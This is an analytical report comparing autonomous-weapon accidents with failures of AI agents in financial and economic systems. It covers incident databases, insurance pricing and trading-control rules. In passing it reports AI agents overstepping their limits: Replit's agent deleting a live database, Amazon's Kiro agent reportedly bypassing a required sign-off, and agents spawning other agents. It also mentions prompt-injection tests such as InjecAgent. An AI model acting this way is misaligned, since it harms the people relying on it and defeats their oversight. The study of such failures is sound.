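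The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. If controllers must approve each shot, they can stop the drone after its first mistake. Without that requirement, the drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles.

Suppose a flawed autonomous drone carries six missiles and fires one at a wrong target every ten minutes. If controllers stop it after half an hour, it fires three. If nobody can reach it, it fires all six. Fifty drones with the same flaw could fire 300. Human crews make mistakes too, but fifty crews are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

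The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, limits potential damage in a similar way. It requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get an operator's input before continuing, but it does not ban them. A payment permission that expires after an hour and works at only one shop places equivalent limits on a software agent.

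### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control computer and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's inquiry. The Patriot system misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. It sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they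 had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry found many contributory factors:

- The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
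- A second, unencrypted identification code might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the crew as inexperienced, while the Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained. The crew could have been both, because their training covered the wrong problem.

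After this shootdown, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery gave a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the system from standby to ready. According to Scharre, this amounted to an order to shoot because the battery was set to fire automatically, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten. The Patriot missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre reports that Army investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

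Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version, relayed from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses. The system recommended firing, and the operator approved without independently checking the information. The two accounts disagree about what the operator decided, but in both a person acted before the launch without establishing that the missile was real. Standby was also a weak precaution, because crews had to leave it as soon as they saw an apparent threat, real or false.

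Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody died.

Scharre argues that the crews still limited the harm because they regained control after each mistake, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. That is plausible, particularly for the fault behind the Tornado's loss, which many other aircraft could have triggered. But it is a judgment about what would have happened, and in both cases the crews failed to prevent the first mistaken shot.

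### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Patriots fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. Some accounts add the F-16 incident and count three mistakes in 12, but the Patriot didn't fire in that case, so two in 11 is the better measure of mistaken shots.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights while about 60 Patriot batteries (54 according to U.S. Army, 2004) were in the field. Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 of those flights.

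Both figures are correct. They differ because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A system that wrongly attacked one friendly flight in 10,000 would have shot down about four aircraft, and nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly. A very accurate system can therefore be wrong in a large share of the cases where it acts, if real threats are rare enough.

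Huge volumes also expose rare faults in economic systems, as the British flight-planning failure showed.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. According to Brookings, by 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, with a person deciding when to fire. Crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule therefore doesn't protect an aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile, as it did when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

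### The two classes compared

| | Software agents in economic infrastructure | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Mostly lost money and interrupted services | Mostly death, injury and destroyed equipment |
| Can people undo it? | Often in part, through refunds, cancelled trades or restored data | Not a death, though they can replace equipment |
| Physical limits on action | Few; credit, account balances and built-in controls set the limit | Ammunition and fuel |
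| Reach | Any account, market or computer the agent can access | The range of the vehicle and its weapons |
| Speed | Up to thousands of actions a second | Usually seconds to hours per attack |
| Hidden or hostile counterparts | Competitors' secret programs, and sometimes manipulators | An enemy trying to make the weapon fail |
| Ability to halt | The operator, bank or exchange can usually cut access | Depends on contact with the weapon; nobody can halt both sides |
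| Testing | Past data, simulations and trials with small sums | Exercises and simulations that only partly resemble combat |
| Who investigates | Firms, regulators and sometimes courts | Mainly the armed forces |
| Who is liable | Usually the operator or customer, depending on law and contract | The commander is responsible, but victims may be unable to sue |

Most of these contrasts are differences of degree. Money can't make up for a pilot's death, but the F-16's missile destroyed only a radar, which the Army could replace. Some economic losses are also permanent, such as those from mistaken blockchain transfers and nearly all of Knight Capital's trades. The CrowdStrike update caused more than financial harm because it made hospitals postpone operations.

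A weapon's ammunition limits the harm it can do more firmly than most firms limit their software. Knight had set a position limit, but nothing stopped its router from exceeding it. An operator can, however, put a similarly firm limit on an economic agent. An agent with a $500 prepaid card and no ability to borrow can lose at most $500. The trading bot Lobstar Wilde emptied its holdings of one token in a single transfer, but it could not send tokens it didn't have. Conversely, some weapons, such as programs that attack computer networks, have no ammunition to run out of.

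These accidents differ from failures of autonomous weapons more in the number of harmful actions taken before people can react than in how long people have to react. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while each Patriot accident involved one mistaken engagement. Weapons do not always give people less time, but in these cases the Patriot crew had about one minute, Knight's staff had 45, and Nike had months to notice that its factories were making the wrong shoes.

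An enemy may jam an autonomous weapon's communications, feed it false data or learn its habits to provoke a mistake. Trading firms hide their strategies from each other, but they mostly want to profit from a competitor's program, not make it malfunction. UNIDIR notes that an enemy's hostility puts safety in conflict with military advantage. A commander may not want weapons to behave too predictably, because predictable weapons are easier to counter. The commander may also give up monitoring them to keep radio silence, whereas a bank has no comparable reason to lose contact with its payment agent.

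Even so, neither Patriot shootdown required any interference by Iraq. The trouble came from the coalition's own aircraft, radars and procedures.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

People can sometimes stop a weapon very late. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American weapons officer was steering a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he diverted the missile into an empty field. He could do this because he had contact with the missile, a clear picture and only one missile to watch.

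Writers on autonomous weapons worry about situations with many weapons and no time for people to check what is happening. They use the flash crash of 2010 as a warning, because trading programs with different owners drove each other to a result that none of the owners wanted. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 essay in Defense One, describes the military version, a "flash war" in which one side's weapon fires by mistake, the other side's weapons respond automatically, and the fighting grows before any leader has decided to fight.

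The essay gives a harmless example of how quickly such a loop can escalate. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs priced copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect genetics. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each rule was sensible if the other seller's price stayed fixed, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.268 every round. Starting from $100, the price would reach the $23.6 million that Amazon eventually displayed in about 52 rounds.

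The closest military parallel is in computer networks, where attacks need no travel time. Suppose two countries have defences that automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source. If one country breaks into the other's network to steal information, the second country's counterattack triggers the first country's defences, which strike back. As some networks go down, each side brings others into the exchange, and the damage spreads.

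Defense One and Scharre both recommend keeping a person in the decision chain, and both cite Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, Petrov was the officer on duty when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had in fact caused the alarm. The case is strong evidence that one person's common sense can stop an error, but the Patriot crews were also in the decision chain, and they fired. Their training had taught them to trust their system, while Petrov had reason to distrust his because it was new.

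In financial markets, an exchange can stop a feedback loop between automated systems by halting trading. In 2010 the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for everyone at once. Scharre points out that war has no comparable authority.

The incentives to stop are also opposite. A trading firm that switches off its program in a crash protects itself but leaves the market with fewer buyers. A country that stops shooting first makes the war less likely to grow but exposes itself if the enemy keeps shooting. Defense One describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off if both stopped, yet each has reason to fear stopping alone. A telephone line between the two governments may not solve the problem. Scharre notes that the Soviets could have called Washington in 1983, but Washington would hardly have admitted launching missiles if it had done so.

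In a market, very low prices also attract buyers, and wars have no equivalent force. But missiles and aircraft take time to arrive, and leaders can decide not to answer an obvious accident. The conflict between the Patriot and the F-16 went no further, and both belonged to forces under the same overall command. One side in a war can therefore have a shared authority that works much as an exchange does in a market.

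The flash crash is good evidence that separately designed programs can escalate faster than people can respond. It can't show how likely weapons are to do the same, and the argument that a flash war could happen rests on this analogy and on near misses.

### Complex systems or badly bought software

Following Perrow, Scharre and UNIDIR both explain failures of autonomous weapons mainly by complexity and tight coupling. UNIDIR also applies this explanation to the human supervisor. Adding a person as a backup can lead people to take more risks, because the supervisor relies on the machine and its designers rely on the supervisor. A supervisor who can't see what the weapon is doing provides little real backup.

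Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that by the time soldiers receive a system, officials and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect its safety. In one study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70% to 90% originated in the earliest design stage.

The waterfall model, the usual method of military software development, makes this worse. Contractors write down the requirements, then design, build and test the software in a fixed order. Soldiers first use it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding thinks this produces confusing displays and leaves unusual uses undiscovered and known problems unfixed.

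His clearest example of a bad display is the one on the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. The display didn't show how quickly altitude was changing, so sailors had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued with his boss at RCA, the contractor, that the display should show the rate of change.

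In 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a known fault prevented a Patriot air defence system from intercepting it. The system's clock became less accurate the longer it ran. After about 100 hours it was wrong by roughly a third of a second, long enough for the missile to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long without restarting it.

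The Tornado shootdown strongly supports Ding's explanation. Training exercises had repeatedly shown that the friend-or-foe identification worked badly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Scharre's explanation better, and Ding largely accepts this. The false missile track came from an interaction between radars that was hard to predict.

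The two explanations work best together. Poor development explains why the Patriot still had known faults in 2003, and complexity why those faults did harm on a particular night, when the Tornado's own equipment had also failed and the battery's communications gear was still in transit.

As a remedy, Ding proposes involving users early and improving the software in short cycles. His one successful case is a planning tool that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, its developers fixed it within 12 hours with the help of users. This is weak evidence that the remedy would work for weapons, since the tool only scheduled flights and the operation lasted 17 days.

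Economic accidents support only part of Ding's remedy. The failures at Nike and in British flight planning both involved software from outside suppliers, which fits his account. But Knight wrote and ran its own router, and CrowdStrike could update millions of machines within minutes. Both could change their software quickly, and a quick change caused each accident. Early advice from users would probably make both weapons and economic software safer, but frequent releases also need checks before each one goes live.

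Testing has limits for both autonomous weapons and economic agents. On the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, all the onboard computers on eight planes failed as they crossed the international date line, which nobody had tested. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck, according to Reuters. UNIDIR compares weapons with self-driving cars, which Google had tested over more than two million kilometres of real roads by 2016. An army can't gain similar experience of combat without a war. A trading firm can start with small orders in a real market, but these won't reveal how other programs react to large ones.

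Official inquiries may miss the development decisions that Ding considers most important. He argues that military operators usually staff these inquiries and avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot findings and kept the full report classified. The SEC's public order on Knight is much more detailed, but a private firm can keep an accident almost entirely secret if it doesn't have to report it to a regulator.

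Responsibility also tends to fall on the people closest to the accident. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers. According to Ding, it did not hold the developers of the confusing touch-screen steering system to account. Victims may have no claim against anyone. In 1992 a US appeals court ruled that relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner could not sue the government or the companies that built Aegis.

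Knight designed its own software, ran it and paid for its failure, so it had a strong reason to prevent the accident. Someone who connects a language-model agent to a bank account is more like the Patriot crew. This person didn't build the agent and can't inspect it, but under many banks' terms they are responsible for what it does.

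## What the incident records show and cannot show

Public collections of AI failures mainly contain what journalists, researchers and companies chose to publish. They are good evidence of how agents fail, but not of how often they fail or what the failures cost. Financial regulators know more about the costs but keep most of that information confidential.

### How a case enters a collection

The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, and its editors group all reports of one event into a single incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Nearly every entry has a date, a description, the system, its alleged operator and the people harmed. Labels for the type of harm or the technical cause are optional, and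 editors fill them in inconsistently.

Editors choose the cases in AIAAIC, a collection of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies", by hand from public sources. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event and uses software to write many of the labels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and relabels them by cause, type of harm and severity, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

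The collections also differ on whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Suppose an agent tries to pay a company's wages twice and the bank blocks the second payment. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC could both list this as an incident, because their definitions include near misses and potential harm. Under the OECD's definition, it would be at most a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

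Many cases appear in only one collection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared entries with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six events in both. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two separate counts by multiplying them and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The same method gives an estimate of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 events, while the two collections together list 30.

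This estimate is rough. Both collections depend on the news and tend to find the same cases, which makes 53 too low, but some events may be in both under different titles, which would make it too high. It also doesn't cover accidents that never became public.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, compiled by Kumar and colleagues, covers failures of AI agents disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, and they excluded 52 leads that lacked such support. One curator decided the labels and a second person checked them all, but could see the curator's choices, so nobody has tested whether two people working independently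 would label the cases the same way.

The Registry separates events in which someone suffered a real consequence from those that only showed what could happen:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

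The 92 safety failures come closest to accidents, but 44 of them involve physical machines that control their own movements, and in another ten the system didn't take the harmful action itself. In the remaining 38 accidents, a generative system acted, such as a language-model agent, and 34 of these did real harm. They come from every industry and include the July 2025 deletion of a live database by Replit's agent.

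The Registry has 336 records in which a generative system acted, including attacks, disclosures and demonstrations. Real harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24%. That share mostly reflects what researchers publish, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures hurt someone. Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations make up 242 of the records, and only three of these involved real harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to about 19% even if agents were no safer.

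Kumar and colleagues tested this by removing the ten websites that supplied the most records, which raised the share of records involving real harm to 40%. Those ten sites had supplied 170 records, of which only 14 involved real harm. One of them had supplied 75 records, none involving real harm.

Neither percentage is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were in use. If the 34 harmful accidents happened among 10,000 agents, 0.34% of the agents had one. Among 10 million agents, the share would be 0.00034%.

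The Registry's records also can't establish whether greater autonomy is more dangerous. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records are disclosed weaknesses, while over half of the records about fully autonomous agents are attacks or accidents in real use. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole Registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, they got 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

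The fields that matter most for economic harm are nearly empty. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse the financial loss, the agent's authority or whether anyone could reverse the action, because too few sources reported them. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report whether a safeguard worked. The collection also underrepresents cases where a safeguard did work, since an agent that hits a spending limit and stops rarely makes the news.

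Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it stands to benefit from alarming numbers. But they repeatedly warn against treating their counts as measures of risk, and they published enough detail for others to check how each of their choices affects the results.

The Registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a widely used test, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database while carrying out an ordinary request.

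### The 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues reached a larger number by using a broader definition of an agent. In June 2026 they searched all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, or the words "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept 695 after dropping 135 that didn't involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure, and 68 where the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

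They then checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of the true total.

Many of the 695 cases have little to do with agents that handle money. They include a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, a smart speaker that played loud music at night, and incidents with companion chatbots. The system took the lead in only 242 cases. In the other 453, the user took part in each step.

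One result bears on time to correction. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and the system was leading in 54 of them. This is partly true by definition, because a system counts as leading when the user isn't involved at every step. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of such differences, since their counts cover only what people reported.

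A collection of incidents can also present one side of a dispute as fact. Wang and colleagues list the December 2025 interruption at AWS as a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required sign-off, but do not mention that Amazon blamed user error.

### A warning filed as a hazard

The OECD's monitor includes events that have not happened. For example, *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* records a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that autonomous AI could manipulate markets and create crises for profit. According to the page's explanation, which is marked as AI-generated, the warning is classified as a hazard because the harm is plausible, although "no incident has yet occurred."

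The monitor's rules allow this, and a list of credible warnings can be useful, but counting its entries can mislead. The page is labelled with financial services, economic harm and affected consumers, so a search for financial harm would include the page unless it excluded hazards. Sarah Breeden's warning of June 2026 has a separate entry. If the Bank's officials gave ten speeches about trading agents in a year, the number of entries could rise by ten even if nothing changed in the markets.

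### What regulators know and the public does not

Trading errors can be missing from public incident databases. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched regulators' websites for AI-related financial incidents since 2010 and found 20 algorithmic trading errors. They found none of the 20 in four public databases, including AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

The gap is real, but 20 is not a full count of trading errors since 2010, because the search relied on English-language sources and regulators usually publish a case only when they take action against a firm. One of the four databases, AVID, mainly lists weaknesses in AI models, and Krawczyk and colleagues found only ten incident reports on its site, so the absence of trading errors there means little. The AI Incident Database does not leave out trading altogether, since Krawczyk and colleagues mention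 an entry in it about a trading algorithm and a flash crash. Database editors may also disagree about whether a fixed-rule trading program counts as AI.

Financial firms report many failures to their regulators in confidence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for firms since January 2025, requires banks, investment firms, trading venues and others to report major technology incidents. Firms must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

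Firms report on the forms how long the disruption lasted, what caused it, what it cost and how much money they recovered. Supervisors therefore hold much of the information the Registry lacks, while the public normally sees only anonymised totals. Even supervisors may find it hard to count accidents caused by agents, because an agent's bad decision could fit several of the form's main categories of cause: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external events.

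In the United States, the SEC's Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading venues to notify the SEC immediately of significant system failures and to follow up in writing within 24 hours. The SEC keeps these filings confidential, though an exchange generally has to inform the members affected. The rule doesn't cover most brokers, so a fault in a broker's own router, like Knight Capital's in August 2012, could cause a huge loss without requiring a report under this rule.

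General AI laws fill little of this gap because they target other kinds of harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. California's law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers. Neither law would require a report of a family's lost rent money. An earlier version of New York's law would have covered damage of $1 billion, more than twice Knight's trading loss, but the final version adopted California's definition.

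Gupta and colleagues give three reasons for secrecy: publication could unsettle markets, reveal trade secrets or invite predatory trading. Predatory trading is a serious concern while an accident is under way. If competitors know that a firm must sell a large mistaken position, they can sell first and push the price down. That danger ends once the firm has closed the position, so it justifies a delay in publication but not permanent secrecy.

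Gupta and colleagues propose a semi-public database that only regulators would contribute to. Each record would have 15 fields, with percentages instead of amounts and no dates or times, to make the firm hard to identify. The fields would show whether a person was supervising and whether a fail-safe activated, but not the loss or how long the failure lasted. Leaving out the duration seems unnecessary, because a duration such as 45 minutes reveals very little without a date.

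The database design was tested on 2,999 artificial records that software had generated from the 20 real cases. The test can show that the database would work as software. Any patterns in the artificial records come from those 20 cases or from the generator, so the records can't reveal further patterns in real accidents.

### Pricing the risk without any claims

An insurer has to estimate both how often agents fail and what each failure costs. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to do this even though insurers had no history of settled claims for agents' accidents. They price each task separately, using the log of the agent's actions, the type of customer and the value of what the agent can reach:

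Expected claim = p × v × (1 − k) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Suppose a failed task would cost $60,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the insurer will pay at most $40,000. The loss above the deductible is $50,000, which the limit cuts to $40,000. The expected claim is that $40,000 multiplied by the probability of a claim, a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the agent caused the loss, and the share the customer does not keep. With a 2% probability, a score of 0.9 and a customer share of 10%, the expected claim is $648. The premium adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

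Xu and colleagues borrow their categories of loss from cybersecurity. They sorted 10,037 security incidents from the public VERIS Community Database into types such as exposed secrets, disrupted operations and unauthorised changes. All but one incident fitted at least one type, but this is weak support for the categories because one of them is as broad as "human or process error". About 93% of the incidents involved exposed private data or secrets, whereas the typical accident with a payment or ordering agent is a wrong transaction. Xu and colleagues therefore don't use the database to estimate how often agents fail.

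The figures for the scale of losses come from 31 public cases, ranging from $812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Only two of the cases are in finance, and the larger loss was Knight Capital's.

In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues cut the average error from $17,700 to $569 by pricing each task from its log instead of charging everyone the same premium. But the simulation generates both the log and the expected loss from the same hidden probability of failure, so the log was almost certain to help. They also used 1,000 real logs, mostly from coding tasks, and assigned dollar values using their own rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, which supports the logic of the rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare pricing methods but are not final insurance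 rates.

One example shows how far the method is from producing a usable price. An agent repairs some software and then changes a live database, with $29,200 at stake. The formula gives a 22% chance of failure and a premium of $12,324 for this one job, which hardly any customer would pay. The 22% comes from preset numbers in the formula, not from a record of similar jobs. The formula gives a 4.7% chance of failure when the agent has so far only read files.

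Their treatment of shared failures is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those estimates. Suppose an insurer's average claim per policy is $100 in a normal year, but there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty model update hits every customer and raises the average to $5,000. With a very large number of policies, the standard deviation of the average claim is:

√(0.02 × 0.98) × ($5,000 − $100) ≈ $686

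An insurer with less than $5,000 available per policy would fail in the bad year. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this figure, just as adding more agents that share a model barely reduces the swings in their average order. Xu and colleagues conclude that such cover needs limits on payouts, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support. In their simulation, even premiums that included a heavy charge for extreme losses covered claims and costs in only about 80% of runs, and fewer customers found the insurance worth buying.

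### What a useful record would contain

Better records would need a few facts that firms often have and public collections usually lack:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Loss | The amount, how the firm calculated it and who paid |
| Authority granted | Every account, tool and spending limit open to the agent, including permissions the task didn't need |
| Time to correction | When the failure began, when someone noticed it, when it stopped and when service returned to normal |
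| Recovery | Money returned, trades cancelled or data restored, and when |
| Near misses | Harmful actions that a person or an automatic limit blocked |
| Exposure | The number of agents in use, the actions they took and the money they handled |

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss was calculated. For example, the tokens that the trading bot Lobstar Wilde gave away in February 2026 had a market value many times what the recipient raised by selling them. Recording every permission an agent had would show whether large losses result from complicated tasks or from giving agents too much access.

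An incident record needs separate times for the repair and the end of the harm, because a single "end date" could mean either. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form doesn't define the term. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the two times were almost 12 hours apart. The time of detection also needs its own entry. In one study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

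Near-miss reports are the only records that show safeguards working. Aviation collects them through a system run by NASA, and Gupta and colleagues report that pilots and controllers can use it without fear of punishment except for gross negligence. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI. Such reports can't show how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to send them, and NASA warns against using its own reports to estimate this.

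Calculating an accident rate requires knowing how many actions agents took, and the bank, broker or model supplier that processes those actions is usually best placed to count them. With that count, and provided someone would have noticed any mistakes, even a year without accidents is informative, like a long run of correct payments in a test.

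## Limits, approvals and stop controls inside firms

Most controls that turn a possible accident into a near miss are simple, such as a limit on order size or a button that cancels all orders. The law has required many of them in securities trading for years.

### What the trading rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue, and it requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the controls must block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total of credit or capital. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to repeat an earlier order.

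The broker has to control these checks itself, so a customer can't raise its own limit during the day. The broker chooses the dollar amounts, but it should be able to explain each one and show how it limits possible losses. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight Capital, whose position limit could not block an order, broke the rule.

The rule doesn't cover futures, so it would not have applied to the E-mini sale in the 2010 flash crash. A size limit might not have helped anyway, because the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

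The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, covers more of the process. Its formal text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. Firms must test their programs, watch them live, have a kill switch and assess their own compliance every year. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, lists the five pre-trade controls that firms need:

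- a permitted price range
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how many times a strategy can run before a person has to restart it

### The controls in the order an action meets them

Testing catches faults before money is at stake. A firm can then release the program in stages, starting with small live trades that staff examine closely. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and their results go out of date. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. If a program's typical order grows by 1% at each weekly adjustment, it will be 68% larger after a year. A language-model agent can also change when its supplier updates the model, even if the firm changes nothing.

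Narrow permissions keep an agent from doing things its task doesn't require. An agent that can read invoices but has no access to the bank can't pay the wrong supplier. This control fails when a permission allows more than people realise, as with the access token in the PocketOS accident. It also can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs. An agent assigned to pay suppliers must be able to make payments, so it could still pay the wrong one.

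A separate account with a fixed balance limits the total loss even if every other control fails. The limit disappears if the agent can borrow or sell short, or if the account refills automatically. An account that holds $500 but draws on the owner's savings whenever it falls below $100 can lose far more than $500.

A check on amounts and units compares an agent's action with separate information, such as the invoice or the usual price. It can catch an agent that pays 20,000 dollars instead of 20,000 cents. The check is useless if that information is missing or wrong, so a program that can't find the information should refuse the action.

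Caps limit how much an agent can commit. A cap on each action stops one huge payment, but an agent with a $1,000 cap could still send $900 a hundred times. A $5,000 daily cap would stop it after five payments. Programs that split large orders create the same problem, because every small piece can look harmless. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the original order and each piece, and to check the running total.

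A cap can also cause an accident by leaving a transaction half completed. In May 2018 Citigroup's London trading firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Monitoring staff saw only the rejected purchase in time. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes the case in its penalty decision, *Final Notice* (2024).

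Human approval can catch an action that is within every limit but makes no sense, such as paying a supplier the firm stopped using last year. It fails when the approver doesn't read the proposal, or reads it on a screen that shows the wrong figure.

Live monitoring is meant to catch harm that the limits let through. It fails when there are too many alerts, when nobody is responsible for them, or when they come too late. RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. At the rate Knight's router traded, that is enough time for about 7,000 trades. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trader's own desk independent.

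A kill switch stops a failure that is already under way. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their outstanding orders immediately, and ESMA says a single decision should be enough. But the switch can't reverse completed trades, and it may cancel one of two offsetting orders and leave the firm exposed on the other. Closing a language-model agent's session may not be enough to stop it. The firm also has to revoke the agent's credentials, cancel scheduled payments and stop any other agents that the agent has started.

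Reconciliation compares what the firm meant to do with what its agent did and what the bank or exchange recorded. It finds duplicate payments and small errors that build up over weeks. It happens too late to prevent an irreversible payment. It also misses an error if the records being compared come from the same mistaken instruction, because they will match.

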